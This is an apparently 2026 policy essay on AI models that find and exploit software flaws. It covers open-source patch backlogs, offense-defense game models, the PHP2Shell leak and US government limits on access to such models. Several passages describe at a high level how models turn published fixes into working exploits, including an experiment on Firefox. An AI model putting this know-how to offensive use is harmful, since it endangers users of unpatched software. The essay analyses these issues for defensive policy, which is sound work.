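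Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that scans a project and sends the results directly to its maintainers, without Anthropic reviewing them first. Maintainers get reports sooner but have to check them themselves, so Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with serious reports.

Curl joined, and two weeks after the service sent its 45 reports, 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to analyze the report and write the fix, according to daniel.haxx.se. One report had the problem backward, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who accepts patches without reading them could make the software less secure.

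Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. If nine in ten reports are marked urgent, the ratings are little help to a team that can't fix everything and has to decide what to fix first.

The outside firms seem to agree with Claude more often. On the November dashboard, their rating matched Claude's for 88 percent of 1,868 flaws. But the sample includes only flaws in the ledger that a firm had reviewed, and Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, so it may leave out many that the firms downgraded. Even in this sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and lowered most of the others to high. Maintainers also know things that Claude may not, such as whether anyone runs the affected code.

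**Volunteers.** A small team looks after curl. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes receiving about ten new reports a day and spending most of a week sorting them. The team also limited each contributor to two open proposals for changes because many people were submitting AI-written code they didn't seem to understand.

Money helps only if it reaches the people doing this work. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic's $35 million fund of credits will support patching in widely used projects, tools that automate scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Such tools could save maintainers a lot of time. But credits can't pay a volunteer to take a month off their regular job, and someone still has to approve each patch.

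**Installation.** Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, even if nobody has installed it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could let an attacker pose as a bank's website. The wolfSSL project has fixed the flaw. But if an X-ray machine uses wolfSSL, the manufacturer still has to add the new version to the machine's software, test it and send out an update. The hospital then has to find a quiet night to install it.

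Delays in installing patches can use up a short head start. Infosecurity magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the ratings firm Moody's. If users of open-source software are that slow, then when GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, most of them had installed only the patches released by late May. As of May 22, Anthropic knew of 97 patches. Firefox users would have received fixes much sooner because the browser updates itself.

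### What remained when the head start ended

The late-August figures allow a rough estimate of the backlog in open-source code when attackers could first download a comparable exploit-building model. If $f$ is the number of flaws confirmed each month, $r$ the number repaired each month, and $T$ the length of the head start in months, the backlog at the end is

$$B = (f - r) \times T$$

Outside firms had confirmed 4,576 flaws by August 26, and maintainers had patched 421, leaving a backlog of about 4,155. Over the 4.7-month head start, firms confirmed an average of about 974 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 90.

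Maintainers have patched about 100 of Anthropic's findings a month since May. At that pace, clearing the August backlog would take nearly three and a half years, even if nobody found another flaw. But the firms kept confirming more flaws, and by November 2 the backlog had grown to 5,380. Maintainers would have had to patch flaws about seven times faster to stop it from growing.

The estimate is crude. Some confirmed flaws are duplicates, and Anthropic misses some patches. Subtracting every duplicate and withdrawn entry in the ledger would still leave about 3,300 flaws in November. But some patches fixed flaws that no outside firm had confirmed, and subtracting those makes the backlog of confirmed flaws look somewhat smaller than it is. The count also gives a rare crash the same weight as a critical flaw. If maintainers have kept fixing the worst flaws first, the backlog is less dangerous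 than its size suggests.

A longer head start would not have cleared the backlog. Discoveries ($f$) so far outpaced repairs ($r$) that each extra month of searching added to it. Anthropic could have helped more by confirming fewer minor flaws and assigning more people to work on patches.

### A store worth stealing

Stolen reports of unpatched flaws would save an attacker much of the work. The package curl received, for example, contained a separate report for each flaw, with a program to reproduce it and often a suggested patch. The six security firms that check Anthropic's findings hold similar material.

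Healey estimated that the US government held dozens of secret flaws. Anthropic and its reviewers have confirmed thousands of flaws that remain unpatched, though most are probably far less useful than the ones a spy agency would choose to keep. The tens of thousands of unchecked candidates would also be worth stealing, because a thief with GLM-5.3 could test them for working exploits without waiting for six security firms to review them.

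Other people can also find these flaws without stealing anything. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case described by VulnCheck, the other finder was a defender, the security startup AISLE, which found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If others found flaws in the August backlog at the rate measured for Chrome in 2017, they would find about 395 within three months.

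There is little sign so far that attackers have used Anthropic's findings. Of the 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that attackers have exploited, and it doubts on this evidence that the flaws are much use to attackers. But the count leaves out flaws Anthropic hasn't made public, and many of the listed flaws had a patch by the time attackers could read about them, which is the aim of coordinated disclosure.

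Since October 26, the curl project has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this lets anyone help assess and fix the less severe flaws. Attackers can read the reports too, but more than 90 percent of recent submissions fell below high severity, and the maintainers decided that keeping them all secret was no longer practical.

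## Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more

The curl project handles minor flaws in public, betting that the extra help outweighs the danger. A developer that gives a strong model to more people makes a similar bet with more at stake. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offense-defense balance*. They first applied the idea to armies and borders, and later to computers.

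Harvard's Belfer Center warns against saying that all of cyberspace favors attackers. It considers the balance between offense and defense meaningful only for specific operations, goals and adversaries. A model could help a bank defend itself against a criminal gang and still leave a hospital more vulnerable to that gang. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that "offense-defense balance" can refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how much effort they take. It recommends looking for policies that help defenders, whichever side is ahead now.

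### When both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) expect that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment will help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if two neighboring armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops at a gap in the defender's line, and somewhat larger armies only make the breakthrough bigger. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can hold the whole border.

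With software, an attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, of which the defender finds $D$ and the attacker finds $A$. If both search at random, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

$$S = A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

The term in parentheses is the share of flaws the defender has missed. Suppose the hospital's X-ray program has 100 flaws, and the company that makes it always finds as many of them as a criminal gang does:

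| Flaws each side finds | Gang's zero-days if the company repairs everything it finds | Gang's zero-days if the company repairs 12 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 28.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 70 | 21 | 64.1 |
| 90 | 9 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

In the middle column, better tools help the gang until each side finds half the flaws. After that, better tools help the company, because the gang finds fewer and fewer flaws that the company has missed.

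Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. The last column instead assumes that the company repairs about 12 percent of the flaws it finds, which is the share of Anthropic's open-source reports with a known patch in November. At that rate, better tools keep helping the gang until both sides have found every flaw. If the company repairs a share $p$ of the flaws it finds, the gang's zero-days peak when each side has found $N/2p$ flaws, which is more than $N$ if $p$ is less than half. In this model, defenders have to repair more than half of the flaws they find before better tools for everyone can start to favor them.

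*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also objects that the shift in advantage toward defenders depends on companies investing in defense, and that an attacker who invests anything has the advantage over a company that invests nothing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that programmers add no new flaws and that attackers and defenders search independently. Programmers add flaws all the time, so defenders would have to find most of the existing ones faster than new ones appear. But an attacker and a defender who use the same tool may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

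We can also use the formula to compare release policies. Suppose the current public model finds 30 of the 100 flaws, a new model finds 60, and the company repairs every flaw it finds. The gang has 21 zero-days if the developer withholds the new model from everyone, 24 if everyone gets it, and 12 if only the company gets it.

How long the benefit lasts depends on how much the searches overlap. When the gang eventually gets the new model, a random search would find 24 of the 40 flaws the company had missed, so the head start would have gained time but no lasting protection. If the model finds the same 60 flaws for everyone, the gang would find only flaws the company has already repaired.

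### Whether finding flaws improves security at all

In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws helps defenders much. As Garfinkel and Dafoe summarize the argument, an attacker would probably never have found the flaw that a defender finds, so removing it does little to hinder the attacker. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100 at random. On average, the defender would find only one of the attacker's 100 flaws. Meanwhile, every attacker would learn from the defender's disclosures about 100 flaws that many users have not yet patched. According to Landolt and colleagues, Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software.

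Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found some evidence the following year in the history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They studied fifteen versions released over seven and a half years. About 62 percent of the flaws reported in that time were already present at the start, and reports of these old flaws became less frequent, as one would expect if people were using up a limited stock.

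The decline was slow, though. Half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point. Reports can also fall because people are searching less. And old flaws still remained, since Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD in 2026 that was about 27 years old.

Rescorla's doubt depends on attackers and defenders rarely finding the same flaws. If AI leads them to the same ones, each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would use. Landolt and colleagues cite a 2019 model by T. J. Canann in which disclosure helps only if zero-days are so cheap that attackers would strike anyway and enough users install the patch. AI makes the first condition more likely but does little to get users to install patches.

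### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask the broader question of when publishing research reduces its misuse. They wrote after OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, when both sides of the dispute over that decision were borrowing ideas from software security.

To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers could use the knowledge and whether they would get it anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a model's weights extends this zone to people who could never afford to train the model. A skilled hacker in Addis Ababa would fall in the zone, while a spy agency with its own exploit writers would gain less.

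Defenders also differ in how much a published model helps them. Microsoft needs one less because it can do much of the defensive work on its own, and a small hospital can't do much even with the model. The company that makes the hospital's X-ray software may gain the most.

To judge the benefit to defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. In software, all three favor defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update automatically.

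Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. In the 1960s, publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country build nuclear bombs but would not have helped it build better shelters.

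In biology, a paper that helps someone make a dangerous virus may do little for the people trying to stop it. Scientists have worked on HIV for decades without producing a vaccine. Even when a vaccine is possible, defenders have to develop, test and manufacture it, then give it to millions of people. In the formula, $p$ is close to zero, so every shared improvement helps the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biosecurity already favors offense and that AI may increase that advantage. A strong case for releasing a model that finds software flaws therefore does not justify releasing one that can design viruses.

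Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main examples are fake text and cloned voices, which exploit habits that no software update can fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Mythos Preview mostly attacks software, which can be patched, so their argument for caution applies less directly to it. But the argument applies more to an old X-ray machine than to a browser that updates itself, because a fix for the machine can take years to arrive, leaving it vulnerable until then.

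They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. This conflicts with Commey's condition for a head start, under which a rival's model can stop withholding from working. Commey's approach better predicts the effect of one developer's decision. But if every developer reasons that way, each can cite another's model as a reason to release, and all of them release.

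### Release as a game

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out time. In their model, a flaw that both sides find does no harm, but in practice the defender has to repair it before the attacker exploits it. *The Oracle's Gambit*, which Landolt and colleagues published at a game theory conference in October 2026, is about that race.

It treats release as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a decision first and the others respond. The developer moves first by choosing $W$, the number of weeks that only the defender has the new model. If $W$ is zero, the attacker and the defender get the model at the same time. The developer can also choose an embargo, under which neither gets it.

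The defender and the attacker then race over up to three flaws. The defender tries to ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install, while the attacker tries to build a usable exploit. Each side attempts one step per week, and a better model makes success more likely. A weekly attempt to build an exploit succeeds 26 percent of the time with Mythos Preview, compared with 14 percent with Opus 4.6.

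A step that succeeds with probability $\kappa$ each week takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out attacks that start from the patch, gives these times:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
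| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides makes both faster, but it doubles the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three. The defender ships first only when the attacker is limited to the older model.

In the full game, the defender also benefits from being ahead, whatever the general level of ability. When both sides move together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely change. For Mythos Preview, the best window of defender-only access is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release to both sides, it lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27 and cuts the defender's losses by about a quarter.

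These figures depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the weekly chances of success from benchmark results. When they varied these estimates, some period of defender-only access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of runs. The best length for that period is less certain. It depends on an assumed cost of delay, because no public data show what waiting costs a developer, and it falls to 12 weeks if the race covers one flaw instead of two. Landolt and colleagues say that the game identifies a strategy but not a precise duration.

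The game also makes the defender's job easier than it is in practice. The defender can see the attacker's progress and handles at most three flaws. A curl maintainer who receives ten reports a day can't see any attacker's progress and can't spend a week on each report. Landolt and colleagues find that how quickly the defender writes and tests patches affects the outcome more than any other ability in the game. A developer that gave defenders a model but no help with patches would therefore lose much of the benefit.

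The game also assumes that the attacker gets the new model only when the developer allows it. But in 2026, the weights of GLM-5.3 came out 143 days after the Mythos announcement, 25 days before the recommended window would have ended. The game includes no safeguards, so "public release" means that attackers get the model's full capabilities. The game is a good argument against publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April, but it doesn't cover a release like Fable 5, where both attackers and ordinary defenders get a weaker model's answers to security questions.

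Unlike Garfinkel and Dafoe, Landolt and colleagues find no point at which better tools for everyone start to favor defense. This is because, in their analysis, the defender can't run out of flaws to find within one race, and users install patches at the same pace however good the model is. Both results can be right. A mature browser with a large security team could run low on serious flaws, while the race to find flaws in a hospital's old equipment continues indefinitely.

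### The flaws of October 2026

On October 21 and 22, 2026, so many serious security flaws and break-ins became public that the newsletter AINews wrote of a "Black October," according to Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026). The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, a programming language. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that PHP powers about 70 percent of websites and that the flaws were more than a decade old.

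The flaws, together known as *PHP2Shell*, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in under the right conditions. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. When a request ran out of memory at a critical point, PHP sometimes kept unfinished data and used it as if it were complete.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, both found the PHP2Shell flaws and built exploits for them using closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was working in an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet, and Wiz belongs to Google. The people known to have used AI on PHP2Shell were therefore defenders, and their models came from companies that could monitor and restrict their use.

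An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, before AI did, but nobody could work out how to exploit it then. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fix then stalled, and that the PHP Foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. Without an exploit, the maintainers had left the flaw open for two years, so the models helped mainly by showing that it was dangerous.

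The researchers and the PHP team had agreed to keep two critical PHP flaws secret until Thursday, October 22. On Tuesday, someone posted on the forum Hacker News that the flaws were about to be announced. *PHP2Shell* (2026), published by The Hacker News, an unrelated news site, reports that the post gave a date, a severity score and the flaws' identifiers, but didn't explain how they worked. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed the leak. That evening, the PHP team announced a release for 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, leaving website owners aware of the flaws but unable to patch them for more than 18 hours.

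More leaks followed. According to Silcock, the PHP Foundation blamed Calif for a leaked video of the exploit working, and the software company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to work out the flaws from the fixes.

Silcock, citing the security company ELLIO, writes that attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the patch came out. Nobody has shown which tools they used. They may have used an open-weight model, a closed one or no model, and they may have worked from the leaks or already known about the flaws.

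The early warning also helped defenders, who could take servers offline or prepare to update them. Whittaker concluded on October 30 that mass website hacks had largely not happened. Some critics think they were never likely. Silcock cites an argument that language models tend to build exploits on unrealistic assumptions, such as a server that already runs files an attacker has uploaded. The reported attacks are a reason not to dismiss PHP2Shell entirely, but they don't show how many sites were at risk.

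Many servers could not get the official patch. The Hacker News cites a count of about 884,000 machines that reported a PHP version too old for security updates, 59 percent of those that reported any version. At the time, nobody had confirmed that versions that old had the flaws. If they do, the servers' owners have to upgrade PHP, which can break an old website.

Two days after the patches, another flaw that lets attackers run code on PHP servers became public. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that the PHP team was still preparing a fix on November 19. Attackers had almost four weeks to study that flaw before any patch existed, far longer than they had with the PHP2Shell leak.

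Many companies store and build their software with GitLab, often on their own servers. On October 21, GitLab fixed a flaw that let outsiders run code on those servers without logging in. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw had the highest possible severity score and affected every version since 2014. The flaw was in the part of the programming language Ruby that GitLab uses to search text for patterns.

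A researcher known as joaxcar reported the flaw, the fourth in the same component within a month. There is no public evidence on whether AI helped. Four similar finds in a month could come from an AI search or from a person who had learned where to look. GitLab knew of no attacks when it released the patch.

An attacker later targeted the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project rebuilt the server and discovered that upgrading GitLab alone had left the flaw in Ruby open. Even experienced programmers can install a patch and remain vulnerable, and a hospital's technicians could easily make the same mistake.

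### An open model and Firefox

Unlike the October flaws, an experiment from the same weeks shows what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The fastest took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

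The people using AI here were researchers, and they reported an additional flaw to Mozilla. They spent more than $100,000 preparing the experiment, so a criminal starting from nothing could not have done the same with $1,000. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between offense and defense. Fasano and colleagues criticize Z.ai's weak safeguards but accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems.

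### What October can show about release policy

Calif and Wiz found PHP2Shell using closed models, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped them. They also didn't need Mythos Preview. Security companies used strong models to find serious flaws and reported them privately, which is what supporters of graded access want. But controlling access to a model doesn't control what people do with the flaws it finds. The disclosure failed because people talked, posted a video and published fixes too soon. A larger program would give more people the chance to make such mistakes.

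Two teams found the same flaws with different models, so attackers with similar models could probably have found them too. This is evidence against Rescorla's premise, but it is only one case, and the 2024 audit may have led both teams to the same part of PHP.

The number of flaws that became public is a poor measure of harm. It mostly reflects the flaws defenders have found, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call $D$, while harm depends on the flaws attackers can still use. A month with 500 disclosures and quick patches could leave people safer than a month with 50 disclosures and slow patches. A month with few disclosures could even be the most dangerous, if attackers have found flaws that defenders haven't.

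Judging the release policies would require knowing how October would have gone if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, or if nobody had searched PHP with AI. In the last case, both flaws would still be open. Nobody can observe these alternatives. The wave of flaws made Lambert less confident that an early open-weight Mythos would have been harmless, but that wave could have happened under any of the policies in dispute.

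Investigators could check whether break-ins through newly patched flaws became more common after August 28, when GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, and whether they rose more for software with public source code, where fixes are easiest to read. They could also compare break-ins on PHP servers that received the October patch with break-ins on servers too old for it. If nearly all the victims were running old versions, faster upgrades would probably have protected them better than any restriction on models.

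## Who decides which defenders get access

In the spring of 2026, a company that wanted to use Mythos Preview had to persuade Anthropic to grant it access. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios. By late June, they also needed the US government's approval.

### The developer as gatekeeper

Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, writes that Anthropic is "behaving like a regulator" because it sets the terms of disclosure, access and deployment. But Anthropic sells to many of the companies it chooses between, which a regulator isn't supposed to do. Suppose two security firms compete for a contract to protect a hospital and only one has Mythos Preview. That firm can offer better tests, so Anthropic's choice may decide who wins.

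Four employees of the American cable company Comcast make a similar complaint in a paper published by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. They write that a rejected company can't tell whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships." They add that no single developer knows all the technology that phone networks, power companies and banks depend on, so a private list will leave gaps. Few of Project Glasswing's first members came from power, water or healthcare, which supports this claim.

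Anthropic also benefits when people believe its model is uniquely dangerous, and it holds most of the evidence about whether that is true. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier (2026) argues that release decisions are "more than one company's responsibility" and wants developers to share more information while governments work out regulation.

In Anthropic's defense, withholding the model also cost the company sales. For nine weeks ordinary customers couldn't buy its best model, and it offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Publicity and grateful partners may have made up for some of this, but outsiders can't tell how much. Anthropic also knew the model better than anyone else in April, because its engineers had spent weeks testing it.

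The best argument for letting developers decide is speed. Anthropic gave defenders access on the day it announced its model. President Trump signed an order on such models 56 days later, and the framework it called for was ready 119 days after the announcement. The weights of GLM-5.3, which built exploits about as well as Anthropic's model, came out on day 143. If defenders had waited for the government's framework, they would have had a head start of 24 days instead of 143.

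That is a stronger justification for Anthropic's decision in April than for letting a developer make the next one, because a government that writes its rules in advance can apply them on the first day.

### The June 2026 restriction

The government had tried to influence Anthropic's choices before June. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that the administration resisted a plan to add 70 organizations to Project Glasswing. According to CEPA, officials cited security risks. Their concern was reasonable, because a larger program is more likely to leak.

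Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary arrangement. A developer can ask the government whether a new model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model." If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. Under the order, nothing in this arrangement authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

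Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so Glasswing's members could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

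The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

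Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives the second ground some factual basis. But the rule concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreigner in the world. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, even though it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if they handed over no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

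The department never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters privately, but usually to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers. The article adds that nobody explained why the order singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, so some people suspected that the government was punishing it.

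Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organized a protest letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos and colleagues, 2026) argues that the research behind the order involved asking a model whether a piece of code was insecure. Any model that writes secure code has to be able to answer that question. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, wrote on X that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

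The signatories have good support for their point about the Amazon technique, since weaker models could find the same flaws. Their claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at writing exploits is less convincing, because Mythos Preview had clearly beaten public models on the harder tests. The claim also weakens their complaint that the order took the best tools from defenders, because if other models were just as good, defenders could have switched to them and lost little.

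On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, for users the government had approved. When the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for the rest of Glasswing's American and foreign members.

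Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department should have asked its own researchers before it sent the letter.

Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, advance copies of its reports on attackers, and computing power for testing. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. It received approval for a broad launch 12 days later, on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The center argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, but concedes that the action against Anthropic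 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### Depending on someone else's permission

A foreign hospital that used Fable 5 in June lost access to it, though it had done nothing wrong, because an American company and the American government disagreed over another company's research. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

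The Stimson Center expects countries to conclude that Washington can cut off American AI whenever it likes, and expects some to turn to Chinese models instead. Open-weight models would protect these countries best against a cutoff, because neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off a copy that a hospital or its supplier already has. An order meant to keep a model from foreign intelligence agencies could therefore win customers for its Chinese competitors.

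*Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Project Glasswing's first members were mostly American, and that even before June, sidelined European allies were asking why a private American company was making decisions so important to their security. European governments can build their own models, which is hard, or use both American and Chinese ones, or negotiate access with the United States. An agreement would help only if it limited the US government's power to suspend access without warning.

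A company can partly protect itself by not relying on a single model for its security work. Many signatories of Stamos's letter seem to do this already, since they say they use several models every day. But a small hospital supplier may not have the staff or money for a second model.

### Proposals for a public rule

The Comcast employees call their proposal *Responsible Advanced Access* and model it on coordinated disclosure. They want a public framework that specifies who is eligible, what participants must do in return, the order in which they get access, who coordinates the process and who sets the rules. They don't think this requires licensing or heavy regulation, but they suggest governments may need to help with the cost, as governments sometimes have with repairs.

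Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to run its own program alongside the developers' programs. The National Security Council and the national cyber director's office would lead a task force to identify the most important systems. Officials would then negotiate agreements with developers covering present and future models, including cheaper ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the government knows from classified intelligence what attackers want. It is also responsible for software written for its own agencies, which Glasswing doesn't cover.

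A third possibility is a standing board of agencies that reviews each dangerous model, much as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process reviews each zero-day. The board would decide whether the model should stay restricted and which defenders should have it. The table compares these proposals with the order of June 2:

| | Aspen Digital | Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt | A board like the one for zero-days | The June 2 order |
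|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Organizations whose failure would harm the public or that are well placed to find important flaws, under published criteria | Federal agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure, with priority for national security | Whichever organizations the agencies select | Partners that the developer and officials choose together |
| Appeal | None described | None described | None for outsiders | None, and the order creates no enforceable rights |
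| Time limits | Access in phases, without dates | None | Days for the first decision, then a yearly review | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model |
| Reporting | Participants share lessons with each other | Agencies write plans for using the models | A yearly report with a public summary | No public report required |
| Conflict of interest | Comcast would probably qualify for access | Intelligence agencies would sit on the task force | The NSA would run the secretariat if the board copied the existing one | The NSA's director decides which models are covered |

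The company that makes the hospital's X-ray software would benefit most from published criteria. It could read them, apply, and argue that a flaw in its product endangers patients. Under the federal program, its chances would depend on how highly officials ranked medical equipment. A secret board might consider and reject the company without its knowledge.

None of these designs lets a rejected applicant appeal. An appeal would have to be fast, because one that took a month would use up a fifth of a five-month head start. A reviewer who worked for neither the developer nor a competing applicant could reconsider a refusal within a week or two and explain the decision.

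A yearly review is also too slow for a model whose lead lasts about five months, though it suits a zero-day that might stay secret for years. It would make more sense to let a restriction expire after two or three months unless the developer or the board could show that attackers still had nothing comparable. Otherwise small defenders might still be waiting for permission when criminals already had a similar model.

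The developer should have to publish how many organizations applied, how many it admitted from each industry, and how many of the flaws they found have been fixed. These totals would not help an attacker find a flaw. The yearly reports on zero-days are a poor model because the first public summary omitted the number of flaws the government kept secret.

Conflicts of interest are the hardest problem, because moving the decision to the government replaces a commercial conflict with a different one. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* warns that overreacting to Mythos would give more control to the government, the only legitimate actor with a reason to use the model to make the world less secure. The NSA is a good judge of how dangerous a model is because it breaks into computers itself, but for the same reason it might prefer that some defenders wait for access.

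The June 2 order could give the NSA the model up to 30 days before any hospital supplier gets it, without requiring officials to report the flaws they find in that time. If the 30 days begin only when the model is ready, they also use up about a fifth of a lead as long as Mythos Preview's. It would be better to let the NSA test the model but have an agency that only does defense, such as CISA, choose the partners, and to require the government to report every flaw it finds during early access.

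Comcast's interest is easier to manage. A phone or cable company may well deserve early access, and its employees know what such companies need, but they shouldn't write the eligibility rules alone. The paper suggests a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications as one possible coordinator, and one of its authors has led a working group for that committee.

### US policy in December 2026

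The government finished its voluntary framework in early August and showed it to leading developers at the White House. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials did not plan to publish it, so the public didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other. The Center has no evidence that this has happened, but publishing the list of partners would make it much harder. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to release the framework.

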